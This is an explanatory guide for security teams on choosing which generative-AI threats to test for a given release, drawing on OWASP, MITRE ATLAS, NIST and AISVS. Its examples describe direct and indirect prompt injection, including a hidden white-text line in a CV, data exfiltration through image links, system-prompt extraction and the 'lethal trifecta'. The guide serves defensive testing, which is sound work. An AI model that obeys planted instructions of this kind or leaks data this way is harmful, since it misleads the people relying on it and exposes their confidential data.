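# Choosing which generative-AI threats to test for a given system and release, and what security staff need to know

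## Threats, catalogues, documentation and releases

Generative-AI systems produce text, images, code or other material on request. Many of those that companies offer to staff and customers run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies connect these models to their files, mailboxes and databases, and each connection gives attackers another target. Security teams therefore test these systems before launch and again as they change.

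Published lists of known attacks are long, and some attacks do not apply to every system, so a team has to choose which ones to test. The choice depends on how the system works, what its owners have documented, and what has changed since it was last tested.

### The parts of an application

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* warns, "The model is not the system." (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security.) Suppose a mid-sized company gives its staff an assistant for personnel matters, and an employee asks it about parental leave.

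Before passing that question to the model, the application adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company, such as to stay polite and discuss only personnel matters. It then searches the company's files for relevant passages and adds those too, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives all of this as one long text and writes an answer, which the application displays in the employee's browser. The company may also have given the assistant tools, which are functions the model can trigger, such as sending an email or booking a day off. A system in which a model chooses and triggers actions through tools is called an agent. The application also copies much of the traffic into logs so that engineers can trace faults later.

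Untrusted text can enter through the question box and through retrieval, which the OWASP AI Exchange describes as "a second, mostly invisible input channel". The employee sees only her own question, while the model also receives whatever the search returned. Anyone who can add a document to the shared drive, the ticket system or a web page that the company's software collects can get text to the model without opening the assistant. Untrusted text can also enter through tool results and any memory the agent keeps between tasks.

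Confidential data can leak in several ways. The model's answer may reveal it. A manipulated model can also write a link to an image on an attacker's server and put the data in the web address. When the browser fetches the image to display it, it sends the data to the attacker, without any email tool. Tools that send messages can carry data out directly. Logs may hold the full text sent to the model, including retrieved passages. If a supplier hosts the model, every prompt leaves the company in readable form because the model has to process it.

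The search index in a RAG system is worth reviewing separately. It usually stores each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software find passages with similar meanings. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, such an index rarely enforces the same document-by-document permissions as the system the files came from. The assistant may therefore quote a file to someone who isn't allowed to open it. Deleting a file does not automatically delete its passages from the index, and an attacker who can read the index directly can try to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings.

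### Prompt injection and data leakage

In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that make the model act against its operator's intentions. For example, an employee gets the personnel assistant to answer everything as a pirate by telling it to forget its instructions. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* likens this to social engineering. Practitioners call it a jailbreak when the aim is to defeat the safety training that a supplier has built into the model. The result normally goes to the person who typed the instruction, so the harm often stops there. It can spread if several users share one context or if the model has tools.

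In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the system reads, such as a web page, email or file. Suppose a job applicant adds a line to his CV, in white text on a white page, asking the model to describe him as the strongest candidate. A recruiter who never sees the line asks the assistant for a summary and gets a glowing one. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes that the text doesn't have to be visible to people, as long as the model processes it. Here the user is the victim. If the CV stays in the search index, the same line can also enter other users' sessions weeks later, which the OWASP AI Exchange classes as stored injection.

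Prompt injection works because language models have no equivalent of the parameterized queries that databases use to keep commands separate from the values users enter. When an employee asks a model about an applicant's CV, the system prompt, the question and the CV all reach the model in the same stream of text, and any of them may influence what it does next. The OWASP AI Exchange concludes that, under current architectures, prompt injection cannot be solved in the model alone. It recommends limiting what a manipulated model can access and do.

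Data leakage is the disclosure of confidential data through a model's output, context, logs, tools or training data. OWASP calls it sensitive information disclosure, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* lists personal information and intellectual property as typical types of data leaked. Leakage can happen without an attacker. For example, an employee might ask an assistant when the summer party is, and it might answer with the date, venue and budget from a planning sheet she doesn't have permission to open.

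The label "data leakage" covers many different failures. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separately lists the extraction of a system's prompt, attacks on training data, leaks from other users' conversations and the compromise of connected resources. A test report that records "data leakage: passed" is of little use unless it also states which of these the testers tried.

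Injection and leakage also overlap, because attackers often use injection to cause a leak. The dangerous combination is when text that an attacker controls reaches the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the system can send data where the attacker will see it. The developer Simon Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta", a term the OWASP AI Exchange has adopted. Testers still need to look for injection and leakage separately, because the pirate voice leaks nothing and the party budget leaked without an injection.

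### Threat, vulnerability and risk

Security specialists distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and risks, but published sources mix the terms freely. OWASP, for example, calls prompt injection a "vulnerability" in its 2025 entry, includes that entry in a ranked list of "security risks", and puts prompt injection among the threats in its AI Exchange.

For choosing tests, a threat is a harmful action an attacker could attempt against a system, whether or not that system is open to it. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that would let the attacker succeed. Risk also accounts for likelihood and severity; Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how bad the outcome would be. In the CV example, the threat is the hidden line, and the vulnerability is that the assistant obeys it. The risk depends on how many applicants would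 try this attack and whether a recruiter reads the CVs anyway. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on what the system is used for.

A threat applies if the system meets its preconditions and the harm would matter in the system's actual use. The CV trick, for example, does not apply to an assistant that never reads anything from outside the company.

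### Tests, penetration tests and red teams

A security test checks whether an attack works against a given system under stated conditions. Testers often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to record the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context with every result, because the result depends on all of them.

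Conventional penetration testing looks for ways to break into ordinary software: a weak password, an unpatched server, a database left open. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers to find failures, often without a fixed list of test cases. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) also separates penetration testing from red teaming, and adds the assessment of weaknesses and vulnerabilities as a further technique. Some organisations use "red teaming" to cover much more than security. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* includes harmful behaviour and misuse, so a team that buys a "red-team exercise" should ask what the testers will look for.

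OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* also includes model performance validation, in which testers compare the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs with its specification. This is useful for security as well as quality control, because an unexplained change in behaviour may mean that somebody has tampered with the model or its training data.

The personnel assistant shows why one kind of test cannot replace another. A penetration tester might discover that anyone on the office network can access the search index, while a red-teamer might get the assistant to recite passages from the same index with a carefully worded prompt. Both flaws expose the same data, but fixing one does not fix the other.

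### What a tester receives, and what counts as a release

Before testing, a team usually asks for the system's records. Together these make up the documented system, which is the system as its owners describe it. The table lists the most useful documents.

| Document | What it describes | What a tester gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | The routes of data, instructions and actions between parts | Places where outside text gets in and data can get out |
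| Model card | A model's intended uses, measured performance and known limits | Background on the model alone |
| System card | A supplier's product, usually with its safeguards and test results | Evidence about the supplier's product, but not about what a customer builds on it |
| Component inventory | Models, data sources, prompts, tools and infrastructure, with versions and owners | A list of what there is to attack, and whom to ask about it |
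| Permissions list | What each user, tool and agent may read, change or send | How far a manipulated model could reach |

How much security evidence exists, and who holds it, depends on where the model comes from. A company that rents a hosted model is still responsible for its own prompts, retrieved data and tool permissions, but the supplier holds the evidence about training and infrastructure. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that suppliers are typically not very open about their countermeasures. A company that runs a downloaded model is also responsible for securing the hosting, and one that trains or adapts a model must also account for the training data. Many products combine these arrangements, so the AI Exchange recommends noting responsibilities for each component.

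The team uses the records to build a threat model, which describes the system's assets, attackers, entry points and possible attacks and helps the team decide what to protect and test. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) takes four questions for this work from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of threat-modeling principles: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good enough job? Documents mostly help with the first question. Answering the others takes competence, which is the knowledge and skill a person or team needs to do a stated security task to a stated standard.

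All of this work concerns one release, meaning one fixed version of the whole system, including the model, prompts, retrieval sources, tools, permissions and filters. Suppose the personnel assistant can only answer in text, and the company then connects it to email without changing the model. Before the change, the applicant's white-on-white line could at worst spoil a summary, but afterwards a similar line could make the assistant email the salary file to a stranger. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that a change to a model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence, and it advises teams to version these parts together. Retrieval sources are not strictly fixed, since staff add files every day.

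### The main catalogues

A threat catalogue is a published list or taxonomy of known threats. Five come up often, and they were designed for different purposes.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is the best-known catalogue. OWASP (2026) describes the latest edition, from August 2026, as a guide for developers, architects and security teams to the most critical security risks. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends it for quick awareness but warns that it is deliberately incomplete. Prompt injection ranks first and sensitive information disclosure second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP cross-references the list to a companion, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers systems that act through tools.

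The OWASP AI Exchange is over 300 pages long and covers threats and countermeasures for every kind of AI, including older predictive systems such as fraud detectors. It includes a procedure for selecting the threats that matter for a given system. Its contributors also supply its text for use in international standards.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, so that defenders can describe an attack step by step in shared terms. Its publisher, MITRE, is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

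Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST AI 100-2 to give the field a common language that later standards and practice guides could build on. The report classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They state that their terms are not exhaustive.

None of the five is a test plan. For a checklist of requirements against which to audit an application, the OWASP AI Exchange refers readers to a separate OWASP document, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) say that no single catalogue covers everything, and they offer their own taxonomy of 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Their verdict calls for some caution, because Cisco sells security products and its framework is the only one to earn a full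 "yes" on every row of its own comparison. Testing every subtechnique on every release would take up nearly all of a team's time.

### Three views on what to test

One option is for the team to read the documentation, work out which threats the system is open to, and test only those. For each remaining threat, the team records an exclusion, which states the decision not to test, the reason, and the facts the decision depends on. For example, if the personnel assistant has no email tool, the team leaves out attacks that need one and records the missing tool as the reason.

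Other practitioners prefer to run a fixed baseline of tests on every system of a given kind, whatever its documentation says. They would try the email attacks on the assistant anyway, in case the diagram is out of date or somebody connected a tool without telling anyone.

The remaining view is that testers should explore beyond both the documents and the lists, since an attacker has no reason to stay within either. On this view, the company should give a skilled person a week to test the assistant without a script and follow up anything that looks odd.

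## The case for testing only the threats that apply

A security team has limited time to test each release, and it learns nothing from testing attacks that cannot work against the system. For example, an assistant with no email tool will pass every test in which an attacker tries to make it send an email, and fifty such passes in a report make the assistant look better tested than it is. People who favour testing only the threats that apply want the team to spend its time on attacks that could succeed.

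Another argument for testing only the threats that apply is that it helps teams avoid unnecessary countermeasures. Teams add countermeasures in response to test findings, and the OWASP AI Exchange warns that many are expensive and that some, especially changes to a model's training, can have unintended side effects on its normal work. It describes "many cases of protections in place for threats that effectively don't matter". On the project's website, Dimitri van Zantvliet, director of cybersecurity at Dutch Railways, commends its approach for dealing with real threats "without burdening engineers with irrelevant checklists", though his endorsement does not measure how much effort is wasted.

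Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences. They argue that teams have limited resources and need to know where to concentrate them, but researchers have described so many threats that teams struggle to tell which ones apply to a particular design.

To select threats, the team starts with the full list from the catalogues and removes threats one at a time, with a reason for each.

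### The decision tree

The OWASP AI Exchange publishes its procedure for selecting threats as a decision tree, a series of questions about how a system works and who is responsible for each part. A one-page summary gives two filters for every threat. "When" lists the conditions that make the threat possible in theory, and "Impact" describes the harm it would do, which helps the team decide whether to act.

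The team first establishes whether the model is generative. If it is, the team tests for direct prompt injection when an attacker can give the model input and the output could do harm, for example through offensive text, dangerous information or a harmful action. It also tests for indirect prompt injection if the system puts untrusted material into the prompt. Neither applies to a conventional fraud detector, which takes no instructions. The typical threat to such a detector is evasion, in which someone alters the data so that the model misclassifies it. A spammer might add certain words to an email to get it past a filter. If a language model does the filtering, both injection and evasion apply.

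The threats that apply also depend on who trains the model. If a supplier does, the model may arrive already poisoned, meaning that somebody has tampered with it or its training data to make it misbehave. The customer's main protection is to choose the supplier carefully and check that the model is authentic. A company that trains a model or fine-tunes one (trains a ready-made model further on its own examples) has to guard against poisoning in its own development environment. It also has to consider theft of the model, if the model is valuable, and of the training data, if the data is sensitive.

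Membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, matters only if being in the data reveals something about that person. The AI Exchange gives the example of a model trained on the histories of criminals, where membership shows that a person has been convicted or accused of a crime. A company that uses a ready-made model without fine-tuning it can leave out most threats to training data, though it still has to check the supplier's licences, warranties and contracts.

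Whoever runs the model must stop attackers from changing it after deployment. A supplier that hosts the model has this duty, as it would for any other hosted software. A company that runs the model itself adds the threat to its own list of threats to test.

The team then asks whether the application inserts data into the model's input. Retrieved documents, an agent's memory and the system prompt all count, so the answer is yes for nearly every application built on a language model. Someone who can change this material can change the model's behaviour. If the application keeps the material in a database of its own, such as a search index, someone might also steal it from there. A system prompt needs the same protection if it contains anything sensitive.

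A model's ability to trigger actions mostly affects how severe an attack can be. The same injection might add an entry to a database in one system and close a watertight door on a ship in another. If the manipulated model can reach sensitive data and trigger an action that sends data to an outsider, data theft also becomes a threat to test for.

If the input, including any retrieved passages, is sensitive, the team has to protect it on its way to the model, at the supplier and in the logs. If the application displays text from the model, the team has to consider that the text could contain working code, such as JavaScript that runs in the reader's browser.

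Resource exhaustion stays in scope whatever the answers are. In this threat, someone overuses the system until it slows down or becomes expensive to run. The AI Exchange marks protection against it "always do". Ordinary application security also stays in scope.

### Whether the harm matters

A threat may be possible but not worth testing for. In model inversion, for example, an attacker queries a model to try to reconstruct its training data. The attack may be possible in theory against a model trained on public data, but the model's owner has no private training data to protect.

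Deciding whether direct prompt injection is a relevant threat takes more judgement. The OWASP AI Exchange asks whether it is a problem if a user tries to get offended and succeeds, or if a user extracts a recipe for poison that many other AI systems would also provide. A company may reasonably decide that a user provoking offensive output is not a problem for an internal tool but is one for a children's homework helper, even though the same attack works on both.

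The second filter can also add work. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) considers an assistant for clinical research staff that should answer questions only about how to use the software. If a user gets it to give treatment advice, the answer may breach professional or regulatory limits even when it is correct. A tester who looked only for false or offensive answers would miss this failure. The harm comes from the setting, so the team has to know the intended use before it can judge the result.

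The lack of a motive is a weaker reason for dropping a threat than the lack of a tool, because a team can check whether a tool is missing but has to imagine why someone might attack. The AI Exchange at first treats evasion as uninteresting for a system that diagnoses skin disease from photographs, because patients want a correct diagnosis. It then describes a patient who paints a rash on his skin to claim compensation from a restaurant. Evasion becomes relevant to the same system because somebody thought of another reason to attack it.

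### The lethal trifecta

To steal data through an AI system, an attacker needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta: manipulated behaviour, access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. A team can sometimes show from a permissions list that one of these is missing, and so drop the threat without running any attacks.

The OWASP AI Exchange applies this reasoning to an agent that reads untrusted material and is therefore, in theory, open to indirect prompt injection. If the company worries only about data leaks and the agent has no way to send data to an attacker, the risk needs no treatment. Both conditions must hold. In the earlier example of the job applicant's CV, the hidden line misleads a recruiter without any data leaving the company. A company that cares about its hiring decisions would therefore have to test for indirect prompt injection even if the agent could not send data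 out.

The three conditions can also be spread across several agents in a system. Suppose one agent reads web pages, another queries the customer database and a third sends messages. A team that examines them one by one could clear all three, since none meets all three conditions. But if the first agent can give instructions to the others, text on a web page may be enough to get customer records sent out. The AI Exchange therefore tells teams to look at everything a manipulated agent can reach.

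A system that displays image links can complete the trifecta without any tools. Direct prompt injection doesn't require even image links. The attacker is the user and reads the answer on the screen, so any chat window can expose whatever the model can access.

### A worked example: release 1.0 of a support assistant

Suppose a shop puts a support assistant on its website. A supplier trains and hosts the model, and the shop has not fine-tuned it. The assistant draws its answers from public help pages that only staff can edit, and the website displays those answers as plain text. The assistant has no tools. Its system prompt includes unpublished refund limits. Customers have no accounts, so each customer's browser stores the conversation and sends it back with every new question.

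The table applies the two filters to ten threats.

| Threat | Decision for release 1.0 | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Test | Anyone can type into it, and a false promise of a refund could cost the shop money |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Test | The prompt contains unpublished refund limits |
| Leak of customers' messages | Test the shop's part | Customers type in names and order numbers, and the shop logs them |
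| Resource exhaustion | Test | It always applies, and without a login anyone can run up the bill |
| Indirect prompt injection | Exclude | Only staff can edit the help pages, and the prompt includes no other documents |
| Leak of retrieved documents | Exclude | The help pages are already public |
| Working code or links in answers | Exclude | The website displays answers as plain text |
| Misuse of tools | Exclude | The assistant has no tools |
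| Model poisoned before delivery | Supplier's responsibility | The supplier trains the model |
| Tampering with the running model | Supplier's responsibility | The supplier hosts the model |

The shop still has work to do on the last two rows. The OWASP AI Exchange advises customers to require suppliers to apply any control that customers cannot apply themselves, and then to check the evidence. If the supplier will not explain how it deals with a threat, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier.

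The table simplifies who is responsible for direct prompt injection. The AI Exchange's first step is to check whether the supplier has already done enough, using tests by the supplier or by others. Such tests might show how readily the model gives out dangerous information, but they are unlikely to show whether this assistant will promise a refund the shop never offered, so the shop has to test that itself.

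Testing only the threats that apply reduces the number of test runs. Suppose a general test suite covers four entry points: the customer's new question, the earlier conversation that the browser returns, retrieved passages and tool results. For each threat, it sends 50 attack texts through each entry point and repeats each text ten times, because a model may answer the same text differently. Running everything in the shop's table would take 10 threats × 4 entry points × 50 attacks × 10 repeats, or 20,000 runs. After selection, four threats remain and outsiders control only the first two entry points, so the shop would need 4 × 2 × 50 × 10, or 4,000 runs.

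Real tests vary more than this calculation assumes. Flooding a system with requests is a different kind of test from sending it fifty carefully worded messages, and a customer cannot use a chat window to test how a supplier trained its model. The proportions still show where the saving comes from. Dropping six threats cuts the work by a factor of 2.5, and dropping two entry points halves what remains.

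The main benefit may be saving staff time, which costs more than computer time. At five seconds a run, the full suite takes about 28 hours and the reduced one under six, so either would fit into a weekend. But if one answer in twenty needs a human reader, staff would have to read 1,000 answers from the full suite and only 200 from the reduced one. Alternatively, the shop could keep its 20,000 runs and try 250 attack texts instead of 50 for each remaining combination of threat and entry point. This is probably the best argument for selection, because the shop would replace tests that could not have failed with a more thorough search for failures that could happen.

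### Narrowing by control, by priority and by scenario

Other methods start from the same observation that systems differ, but they do not all remove threats from the list.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is a MITRE framework for people who assess the security of AI systems, written mainly with US federal agencies in mind. It matches threats from the ATLAS catalogue to four parts of a system: its environment (such as networks and storage), software platform, models and data. For each match, it describes the concern and lists relevant safeguards from NIST's standard catalogue of security controls. For example, the environment safeguards for the loss of a model include limits on access. In all, the framework identifies 100 controls that the use of AI may affect.

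This method selects safeguards for an assessor to examine, whereas the AI Exchange's tree selects threats. It also excludes less than the tree does. Kressel and colleagues tell assessors to plan for every AI concern, and for each threat, they describe the risk that may remain after the safeguards are in place. Access controls, for instance, do little against an insider who already has access.

They also divide responsibility more finely than the shop's table does. When an outside service provides the AI, the customer may inherit part of a control and have to supply the rest, so the assessors must establish which part belongs to whom. A single entry reading "supplier's responsibility" could hide the customer's share.

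Zhou proposes that organisations test their highest risks first and expand coverage over time, with the most extensive testing for behaviour that has serious consequences, such as guidance that influences clinical work. This approach postpones tests that the AI Exchange's tree would remove. Postponing is easier to defend when the facts are uncertain, since nobody has to claim that the threat is impossible. But a team that is always short of time may never test its low-priority threats, which are then excluded without anyone having given a reason. Zhou's framework is one author's proposal with one case study, so it offers little evidence about how much of their list teams test in practice.

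Moia and colleagues take the approach closest to the AI Exchange's. They describe a deployment by its lifecycle stage, its type of use and seven design choices, including where the model runs, whether users share it and what resources it can reach. They then examine which threats apply to each of four scenarios. Reverse engineering, for example, affects models installed on users' devices, where an attacker can take the model file apart.

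They also show that the severity of one threat changes with the scenario. In "Impersonating the User", an attacker poses as a legitimate user to obtain information or influence the model. Using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method that rates severity up to 10, they score this threat 6.4 for a cloud application and 5.0 for a chatbot on the user's own device. They attribute the difference to the access the attacker needs. A cloud service can be attacked remotely, while attacking the device requires physical access or, as they note elsewhere, malware.

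This supports adjusting priorities to the design, but only weakly supports dropping a threat. Both scores are medium severity under CVSS, so a team working from the labels would treat the two cases alike. The scores also depend on the method. When Moia and colleagues also rated their whole list with OWASP's risk-rating method, six threats were rated critical, compared with none under CVSS. And CVSS gives the insider threat the same score on a company's own premises and on a third party's infrastructure, even though more people may have access in the second case. A team can use such scores to order its work, but a cutoff score for excluding threats would be unreliable for the same reasons.

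### What an exclusion record must contain

Teams need to write down their exclusions because someone else may rely on them later. The OWASP AI Exchange calls for organisations to document their risk assessment, which controls they chose and why. It also describes a risk register, a list that gives each risk's severity, treatment, owner and status. An exclusion record needs all of this, plus the conditions that would make the exclusion invalid. The shop's record for indirect prompt injection in release 1.0 might look like this.

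| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Indirect prompt injection |
| Release | 1.0, with the versions of the model, prompt and search index |
| Type of reason | Cannot happen here |
| Facts it depends on | Only staff can edit the help pages; only the nightly import can write to the search index; the prompt includes no other documents |
| Evidence | Permissions list; failed attempts to edit a page and write to the index from an account without staff rights |
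| Owner | The named manager who approved the exclusion |
| Reopen if | Outsiders can add text to the help pages, or the assistant gains another source or a tool |

The type of reason for not testing a threat matters because "cannot happen here" and "harm accepted" are different claims. "Cannot happen here" describes how the system works, so an engineer can check it, and a change to the system can make it false. "Harm accepted" is a decision about what the business is willing to lose. Engineers can explain the consequences, but someone with authority over the business has to make that decision, and it can change while the software stays the same.

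In the shop's table, the exclusion for misuse of tools is of the first type because the assistant has no tools to misuse. The exclusion for leaks of retrieved documents is of the second type. The assistant will repeat the help pages to anyone who asks, and the shop accepts this because the pages are public. If staff added a draft price list to those pages, the assistant would repeat that too, and the shop would no longer accept the result, even though the system was working as before.

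If an attack is recorded only as "not applicable", a later reader might think it is impossible when a manager had merely decided that the risk was tolerable. When a team removes an attack because it accepts the risk, the AI Exchange advises keeping it aside in case the context or the company's appetite for risk changes. For an impossible attack, the team mainly needs to watch for changes to the fact that makes it impossible.

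The final test report should also list the exclusions. Otherwise, a reader who sees no failures under a heading cannot tell whether the attacks failed or nobody tried them. In its guidance on testing agents, the AI Exchange tells teams to report the categories of threat they did not test, and adds that "coverage gaps are findings". It treats an untested route into the document collection the same way in its guidance on retrieval systems. The AI Exchange also wants teams to set minimum coverage in advance, including which parts of the system they will test and how deeply, so that they cannot later adjust the scope to fit what they had time for.

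Teams can defend their selection more easily when they report which threats they did not test and why. A manager who reads "indirect prompt injection: not tested, because only staff can edit the help pages" can question the reason, and a colleague who knows that an outside agency also edits those pages can correct it.

### Missing entry points and exits

A team can reason correctly when it excludes a threat and still reach the wrong conclusion if its list of routes into and out of the system is incomplete. Indirect injection is impossible if attackers can only get text into the prompt by typing a question, and a planted instruction cannot steal data if no route leads out of the system. But teams can easily miss a route.

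The shop's record mentions the search index because restricting who can edit the help pages doesn't fully control what text the system retrieves. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, an attacker who can write directly to the index can change what the system retrieves without touching any source document. A database left open by default would allow this, and the exclusion would then fail even though only staff can edit the help pages.

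Even the full record omits a route that Moia and colleagues describe. In copied prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text of a web page. A user copies the text, pastes it into a chatbot and unknowingly submits the instructions. The attack can work on a model with no connection to outside content, because the user pastes the content in.

A customer of the shop might copy an offer from a discount-code website and ask the assistant whether it is valid. The copied text could contain a hidden instruction to add that refunds are available from a fraudster's phone number. None of the facts in the exclusion record would prevent this. The shop could try such texts when it tests direct injection, since they enter through the same question box, but it would have to judge the results differently because the customer would be the victim, not the attacker.

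Teams can also miss ways for data to leave a system. The AI Exchange's example of an agent that cannot send data out mentions email, and a hurried team might check only for that. An agent without an email tool could still leak data through image links. Kressel and colleagues say it can be difficult to find every path by which sensitive information might escape from a complex AI system, and they recommend some continuous monitoring for the risk that remains.

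Records of a system's normal operation may also not show what it does when a part fails. According to the AI Exchange, when the permission check fails, some retrieval systems filter nothing and others fall back on an old stored answer. An attacker may be able to cause this failure. A decision to exclude a threat because of the permission check therefore also depends on what the system does when the check fails.

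Supporters of selection have a good reply to much of this, because a team can test the fact behind an exclusion without testing the whole threat. The shop can make its assistant return an answer containing an image link and check whether the browser requests the image. It can also try to write to the search index from an account that should not have the right. In the earlier calculation, each combination of threat and entry point required 500 runs, while a direct check like these might take a few minutes. The shop may also find that its records were wrong from the start, and it can repeat the check for release 1.1.

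Such checks cover only the routes that somebody has thought of. For a small system like the shop's assistant, a competent team can probably list nearly all of them, but the list grows quickly for agents. An agent with 20 tools can make 400 different sequences of two tool calls and 8,000 of three, if it can repeat tools. The AI Exchange acknowledges that designers of such agents cannot specify every path and side effect in advance. It still calls for threat modelling, along with strict limits on permissions and monitoring while the agent runs.

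## The cases for testing more: fixed baselines and open exploration

If a team wrongly excludes a threat, its test results won't show the mistake. Fixed baselines and open exploration are two ways to catch such errors.

### Why run the same tests on every system

Even a careful team will get some exclusions wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one exclusion in twenty is wrong. The shop's team excluded four threats from release 1.0 of its support assistant. If mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the four is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A company with 40 such assistants would have 160 exclusions and could expect eight of them to be wrong, without knowing which.

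A baseline can catch some of these errors because its tests run regardless of what the team believes. Suppose a web developer switches the shop's chat window from plain text to formatted text so that product links work, but doesn't tell the security team. The exclusion for working code or links in answers would no longer be justified. A baseline that included the image-link test would reveal the change the next time it ran. If the team selected tests for each system instead, someone would have to think of that test for this assistant and remember to repeat it.

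Fixed tests also make results comparable. If the shop is choosing between two models, it can run the same 500 attacks on its assistant with each one. Suppose 60 attacks succeed with one model and 20 with the other, or 12% and 4%. The shop knows the difference did not come from using different attacks. If a different team had picked the attacks for each model, the gap might only mean that one team was better at attacking.

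A fixed baseline is also easier to audit. An auditor can check it by confirming that the prescribed tests ran on the right release and reading the results, whereas judging a decision to exclude a threat from testing requires understanding the system well enough to question the reason given. OWASP presents its AI Testing Guide as an answer to this kind of need, saying that organisations require a "standardized and repeatable way" to verify that AI behaves safely.

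The extra tests may also add little expense or work. Computer time is cheap, and whoever writes a fixed test can save staff some reading by defining failure in advance. A program can detect whether a browser requested an image much more easily than whether a reply about refunds would mislead a customer.

### Verification levels in the OWASP standard

The Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is OWASP's attempt at a common set of requirements. The current stable version, 1.0, has 191 requirements by OWASP's count, in 12 chapters covering topics from training data and input validation to agents and monitoring. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. An organisation chooses its target level based on the system's risk, and OWASP expects most production systems to aim for at least Level 2.

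The testing requirements in *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, a chapter from a March 2026 draft, become more demanding with each level. The wording may have changed before release, since the draft had 14 chapters and the released version has 12.

| Level | Systems it is meant for | A testing requirement from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All AI applications, including internal tools and low-risk systems | Keep a suite of jailbreaks and other red-team prompts under version control, and run it on every model update or release |
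| 2 | Production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data | Measure the rate of harmful output automatically, and flag any worsening beyond a set threshold |
| 3 | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries and high-value targets | Check robustness with attacks designed to defeat the system's own defences |

The shop's assistant would fall under Level 2 because customers use it and type in their names. The personnel assistant would also fall under Level 2 because it handles personal data, although being an internal tool might suggest Level 1.

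A company can meet a good part of the 191 requirements before anyone attacks its system, because the preface to the draft allows testing, inspection or audit as ways of checking a requirement. For example, an assessor can verify that the credentials identifying an agent change on a defined schedule by reading a configuration file. The preface also excludes ordinary application security, such as protection against malicious database commands, and tells organisations to apply OWASP's older standard for web applications, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), alongside AISVS.

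Consultants have begun to use AISVS. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) describes sending it to developers as a questionnaire during design. The security firm reports better discussions, fewer redesigns and a "more consistent security baseline" among its clients, but gives no figures. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, recommends it as a source of repeatable evidence for executives and auditors, but warns against treating it as an annual checklist. Both write for firms that sell this kind of work.

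AISVS is less uniform than its supporters' case for a baseline might suggest, because the choice of level adjusts the work to the system. Several requirements in the draft also apply only under stated conditions. One applies to models that serve "high-risk functions", another defence is required only "where feasible", and a group of requirements applies only to agents. An assessor of the shop's assistant would have to conclude that the agent requirements do not apply to it.

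OWASP's overview of AISVS gives no rule for marking a requirement "not applicable", but teams are expected to make that decision under related standards. For ASVS, OWASP's *ASVS requirements* points to tools that help teams pick a manageable subset and decide whether each requirement applies. OWASP's *Using the ISVS*, which introduces a similar standard for connected devices, says that some requirements may not apply and encourages tailoring. If assessors handle AISVS the same way, a company that claims to meet Level 2 should publish the list of requirements it set aside, because two companies at the same level may have passed quite different checks.

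### Quarterly attacks for certification

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents that appeared in mid-2025, puts more weight on attacking the system. According to the AI assessment company LatticeFlow, control B001 calls for a programme of adversarial testing by qualified third parties, aligned with a recognised threat taxonomy. *Security*, a page on an apparently unofficial site about the standard, describes this as quarterly red teaming against prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a vendor with a commercial interest in the field, says the tests cover more than 5,000 scenarios based on real events.

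A product team under pressure to launch has reasons to go easy on its own product. Outside testers help with this problem, which a good test suite cannot fix by itself. Quarterly testing also catches changes that happen between releases, such as new documents in a search index. But a company that releases every week would ship about a dozen versions between rounds, and it would still need its own tests for those.

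AIUC-1 also seems to allow some selection among its requirements. Mindgard reports that some are optional. According to a wiki page titled *AIUC-1*, an update in early 2026 introduced a questionnaire that sets an assessment's scope based on the agent's capabilities. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an agent with no payment tool could skip the payment requirements.

The same update changed 26 requirements. Frequent revision keeps the tests close to current attacks but makes it harder to compare results over time, which a baseline is supposed to allow. If an agent does worse in June than in March, it may have deteriorated or the tests may have become harder. A certifier can distinguish these causes by keeping part of the old test set unchanged and running it alongside the new one.

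### What a baseline can miss

A system can fail a fixed test suite for something harmless. Suppose a company's internal coding assistant fails 30 of 600 tests because testers got it to swear. Nobody minds, but someone still has to read the 30 answers and either explain them to an auditor or ask the engineers to prevent them. Those engineers might otherwise have spent that time fixing a tool permission that could expose the company's source code.

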